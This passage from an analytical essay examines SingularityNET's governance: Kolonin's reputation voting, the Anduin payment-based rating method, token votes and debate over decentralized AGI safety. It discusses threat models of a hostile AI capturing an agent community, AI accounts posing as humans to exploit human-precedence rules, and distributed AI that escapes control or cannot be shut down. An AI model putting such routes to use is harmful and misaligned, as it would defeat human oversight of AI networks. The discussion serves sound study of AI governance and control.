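Anduin avoids this problem by starting from each buyer's own payments. Suppose a buyer already pays a translation service, and another customer of that service also pays a summarizer. The summarizer then gets a rating from the first buyer's point of view. In the simplest case, that rating equals the smallest of the three payments. To fake this connection, an attacker has to pay the translation service real money and does not get it back. The false rating cannot exceed the amount paid to the service, however many identities the attacker creates. This limit depends on the attacker not controlling any service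 the buyer already uses.

The researchers tested the method on 66 million payments between AI agents and online services, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. They focused on 813 buyers who later tried an established provider they had not used before. With the best version of the method, pushing a false provider to the top of all 813 recommendation lists would cost $8,259, or 20 percent of what those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under the standard method, which recommends whatever similar customers use.

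The protection is much weaker for a single target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291. A dishonest provider that expected to earn more than $291 from one customer would still find the attack worthwhile.

Some of the results favor Kolonin's approach. Buyers' choices were easier to predict by counting the days on which two parties had traded than by counting the dollars exchanged. Counting days put the right provider first for 25.5 percent of buyers, compared with 22.8 percent for counting dollars. Faking such a history takes time as well as money, which was also the strength of time weighting in the 2022 simulation. Newcomers remain a problem. New providers have no rating until a connected customer tries them, and for new buyers the researchers suggest lists of approved providers, which someone would have to compile.

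Anduin also protects against false accounts by giving each buyer a separate ranking. That suits an agent choosing a translator, but proof of reputation needs one score per member that the whole network accepts as voting weight, and a shared score is much harder to protect.

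## Kolonin's safety argument and SingularityNET's claims

Kolonin accepts the difficulties of a shared score because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In the 2022 paper on liquid democracy, he, Goertzel and five SingularityNET colleagues warned that a hostile AI could take over a community of AI systems unless the community had a better way to govern itself.

### The takeover argument

Kolonin and colleagues do not set their reasoning out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

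1. Every community needs an accepted way of reaching decisions.
2. Communities of AI systems will decide things faster than people can supervise. Electing delegates by hand, as in delegated proof of stake, will not keep up.
3. Whoever has the most computing power can capture a system that runs on computing power, and the same is true of money.
4. An AI that turns hostile, or a few people who run one, could therefore take over quickly. The victims might be most people or most of the other AI systems.
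5. Centrally run AI is likely to serve whoever controls it. Even decentralized AI may do so if a few powerful people gain full control.
6. Governing power should therefore depend on reputation that members earn from each other.

The first five steps give good reasons to distrust the existing mechanisms. The conclusion also depends on reputation being harder to capture than computing power or money. The paper's simulations measured fraud in a market and do not establish that.

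One reason to doubt it is that blockchain reputation systems can produce oligarchies, as De Filippi, Shimony and Tenorio-Fornés warn in *Reputation*, a 2020 draft on such systems. People with a high reputation get more chances to add to it than people with a low one. If reputation also carries votes, people with more of it also have more power.

Two readers of the draft raised problems that apply to Kolonin's plan. Balázs Bodó of the University of Amsterdam objected to reducing reputation to a single score, because people trust someone to do a particular thing. An agent that translates Korean well may deserve more translation work, but its skill is a poor reason to give it more say over the network's rules.

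Martin Florian questioned the step from blockchains to government. He thought that Bitcoin has little governance and that most of it comes from a handful of core developers, not from proof of work. If so, a network could adopt proof of reputation and still leave its most important decisions to the people who write its software.

### Open audit and human precedence

The 2022 paper adds two safeguards. All reputations and the ratings behind them are public, so anyone can look for cheating. Ratings from people take "unconditional precedence" over ratings from AI systems.

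Open audit would help mainly after an attack. If AI communities move too fast for human supervision, as the paper argues, a takeover might be complete before anyone had read the audit record. Other AI systems could check it fast enough, but then people would have to know which of those systems to trust.

Public ratings also raise a privacy problem for the people in them. De Filippi and colleagues point out that European data protection law lets people request the erasure of certain information about them, but a blockchain keeps its records permanently. They recommend keeping real-world identities off the record. That protects privacy, but it makes the other safeguard harder to apply, because that safeguard depends on identifying which raters are human.

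Kolonin and his colleagues give no formula for human precedence. On the strictest reading, if ten thousand AI agents rate a service 1 and three people rate it 0, the service scores 0. In a market where programs mostly trade with other programs, people would rate only a small share of the participants. Those few raters would have enormous power over the agents they rated, and the rule would not affect agents that no person had rated.

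The paper does not explain how the network would tell people from AIs. It does identify the anonymity of participants as a critical difficulty for any such system, and anonymity is exactly what would let an AI pose as a person. De Filippi and colleagues describe two general defenses against false identities that a network could adapt:

- **Invitations.** A small group of known people vouches for others, who then vouch for more. Florian replied that an attacker can at least keep the same share of the accounts as the network grows. Someone who controlled 5 of the first 100 accounts could control 5,000 by the time there were 100,000.
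- **Outside identity checks.** A government or company confirms that each account belongs to a real person. This is harder to fool, but it gives the checker power over who counts as human, and so brings back a central party.

Even a perfect check at sign-up would not establish who writes the ratings, because a verified person can hand an account to an AI. Someone might want to do this with a personal agent like Kolonin's. If the agent rates services for its user, the rating could reasonably count as either human or artificial.

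If the network cannot distinguish humans from AIs, the human-precedence safeguard helps the attacker. A false account that passes as human would outrank every honest AI, whereas without the rule it would add just one more opinion, usually with little weight. A hostile system would only need to pose as a few people. Giving human ratings extra weight instead of absolute priority would limit the damage from impostors, but enough AI raters could then outvote real people.

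### What SingularityNET promises

SingularityNET says its goal is democratic, inclusive and beneficial AGI that depends on no central party. Goertzel's *The crusade against the oligopolies*, an undated essay from the period when the project was moving to Cardano, gives the fullest version of the democratic claim. He wanted thinking machines that a vast network of people would control "in a democratic and intensely participatory way", and he thought this was the best way to get AGI that develops in cooperation with humanity.

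Goertzel made a stronger claim about safety in October 2025, when he wrote in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that democratic, transparent and decentralized development is "technically safer" as well as ethically preferable. He reasoned that an AI with thousands or millions of contributors is less likely to end up with one group's narrow and destructive goals. He compared this to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software, but added that nothing can guarantee a good outcome.

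Kolonin's argument supports some of this, but it is narrower:

| SingularityNET's claim | How far the 2022 argument supports it |
|---|---|
| No central party | It gives a reason to avoid central control, but warns that a few people can capture decentralized AI too |
| Democratic | It favors wide participation, but members with more reputation have more power |
| Inclusive | Anyone may earn a reputation, but newcomers start with little influence |
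| Beneficial | It aims to stop a hostile minority from taking over, and does not explain how to give an AI good values |

The last row matters most for safety because a network could make every decision by a fair procedure and still build something harmful, if its members wanted it or did not understand what they were building.

### Who votes at SingularityNET

In practice, SingularityNET has decided major votes by counting tokens. Token holders approved the plan to move from Ethereum to Cardano by over 90 percent, according to AMBCrypto's undated report *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano*. One of the plan's stated aims was further progress toward decentralized governance.

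The next big decision came in April 2024, when SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol proposed to merge their tokens and form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. SingularityNET's holders voted under the rule "one token one vote", according to the Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?*, so one investor with five million tokens would outvote 4,000 people with a thousand each. On 16 April, Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024) announced that the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities had both agreed.

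Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) records Fetch.ai's vote on bringing SingularityNET's token into the merger. Holders cast 240.8 million tokens in favor and 1.1 million against, which is 99.55 percent approval. Turnout was 43.79 percent, and the vote needed 40 percent to count. Because these figures count tokens, the approval could have come from thousands of people or a few large holders.

Before the merger, SingularityNET's token holders could decide matters by voting among themselves. With a common token, they share decisions with everyone who came from the other projects, and anyone can buy more votes on the open market.

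Goertzel's own account of inequality explains why that is a problem. His essay on oligopolies describes Per Molander's argument about people who bet against each other repeatedly. Someone with savings can take a good but risky bet that would ruin a poorer player if it failed, so a small early advantage grows until one player owns nearly everything. Goertzel applied this argument to Big Tech and other cryptocurrencies, but it applies equally to a network where people buy and trade their votes.

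The price of those votes has also fallen. In its announcement, Fetch.ai expected the combined token to be worth $7.5 billion. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, put its market value at $541 million in a 2026 debate with Goertzel, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. At that price, half the tokens would cost about $270 million. A buyer would push the price up, but would also need fewer tokens if many holders did not vote. Some governments and technology companies could easily afford to buy control this way, which is the kind of capture that Kolonin's paper warned about.

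Some tokens reach holders outside the market. Goertzel told Shapira that SingularityNET had kept a reserve from its original sale and could use it to pay developers. Paying developers this way rewards people who contribute work, as Kolonin would want, but they can sell the tokens, and the buyers then get the votes without contributing any work.

*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), a study of ten such projects, describes SingularityNET's governance as a mix of token voting and oversight by its Foundation, which leads strategy and community funding. The study describes the marketplace as tracking reputation alongside payments, but none of these accounts describes reputation as having a role in voting. The system that Kolonin and his colleagues designed for governance seems to have remained an experiment, even though they named SingularityNET as one of its first practical cases.

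Mafrur's broader criticism is that these projects mostly decentralize payments. SingularityNET's AI services run on outside servers, so customers have to trust the provider to use the advertised model and do the work properly. Mafrur also found that decentralized platforms may have few ways to filter out malicious models. He left open whether they can overcome these limits or will remain largely an illusion sustained by speculation.

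Some of his remedies resemble Kolonin's ideas. He suggests limiting large stakeholders' rewards and combining token voting with expert advice or influence based on merit. His view is also more hopeful than his title, and he considers SingularityNET a possible way to widen access to AI.

In the 2026 debate, Goertzel addressed the gap between the vision and its use, though he was not responding to Mafrur. He said the project's main job had been to build infrastructure that would be ready when AGI arrives. He recalled that an economy of AI agents had seemed fanciful in 2017, but said people now expected one. He suggested that customers might eventually pay for an AI system in dollars, perhaps $500 a month, while the agents behind it would pay each other in the Alliance's token.

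This is a reasonable answer to the question of demand, but it leaves the questions of verification and voting open. Goertzel's newest venture, OpenBGI, relies on more conventional governance. It is to have a for-profit and a non-profit arm, with legal agreements to stop the for-profit arm from squeezing out the non-profit one once AGI arrives. He expects OpenBGI to become the biggest user of SingularityNET's infrastructure, which could make much of the network's activity depend on one organization.

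### Whether spreading control makes AI safer

Even if SingularityNET solved all these problems and gave every member a fair vote, that would not make a dangerous AI safe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the danger comes from the way developers now build AI, regardless of who owns it, and they make no exception for decentralized projects.

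Shapira also said in the debate that he could not see what would keep power in balance among many independent groups that each had AI far more capable than people. Having more developers can also increase the risk of an accident. For illustration, if each developer independently had a 1 percent chance of building an AI that escapes control, a hundred developers would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

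Such a system could also be harder to stop. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, and a government can order it to. Goertzel wants AGI to run on a global network with no central owner, and hopes to draw on people's phones and laptops as well as server farms. If that system began to do harm, nobody might have the authority or the technical means to shut it down. Goertzel acknowledged the concern, telling Shapira that people could see such a network as essential to good AGI or as "really scary", depending on how much they trust the leaders of the United States, Russia and China.

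Kolonin defends the safety of decentralized AI mainly by comparing it with concentrated control. He thinks the riskiest period will fall between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will still be trying to use these systems for their own ends. He would rather see many groups around the world with such systems than Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlling one in an arms race. A rational and democratic world government might do better than either, but he does not expect one in time.

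He predicts that a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, will come next. AI systems could exchange parts of their knowledge directly, without using language, which is slow. He argues that cooperating systems can solve more hard problems than competing ones, which is some reason to expect AI systems to cooperate with each other. This is much less reassuring for people, since the systems could cooperate against them, and Goertzel granted that a mindplex could be malevolent.

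He therefore relies heavily on an AI's initial values. He believes he has a fairly rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate, well-designed superintelligence would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself. He has no such argument for systems barely at human level, and he has not convinced himself that an AI with bad values would improve. So by his own account, the outcome depends on who builds the first AGI and how, and decentralization helps only if it leads them to build a better one.

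Goertzel and Shapira are partly discussing different situations. Goertzel's safety claim is about many people sharing control of one AI, which could filter out one faction's extreme goals. Shapira worries about many people each controlling their own AI. SingularityNET allows both, because it aims to provide shared infrastructure but also lets anyone put an agent online. The benefits of shared control do not extend to an agent that only its owner controls.

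Kolonin's 2022 paper suggests a different reply. It already accepts that decentralization is not enough, and relies on reputation to contain bad actors. An agent that cheated or caused harm would lose standing, and with it votes and customers. That penalty would matter to an AI that needs the network's cooperation, but it would not stop one that could steal money, break into computers or copy itself elsewhere, because none of those things requires a good reputation. The paper deals with the capture of a community's decisions, which is only one of the ways an AI could become dangerous.

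### How concentrated AI is in December 2026

The concern about concentration is well founded. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. In the 2026 debate, Goertzel said he would speed up AI progress for everyone if he could, partly because he expected his own group to reach AGI before its rivals. If he is wrong about that, speeding up progress would bring forward the outcome he fears, in which a few powerful organizations reach AGI first.

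Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a public closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

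Open weights spread the use of AI more than they spread control over its development. People who download a model can run and adapt it without the developer's permission, but they had no say in how the developer trained it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Open weights fall some way short of the participatory development that Goertzel describes, but they weaken the three companies' control over who may use advanced AI.

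It also makes the objection about stopping dangerous systems more pressing. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, hacking abilities that a company restricts today will be available to anyone with enough hardware by mid-2027, and no company or network vote can recall a model that people have already downloaded.
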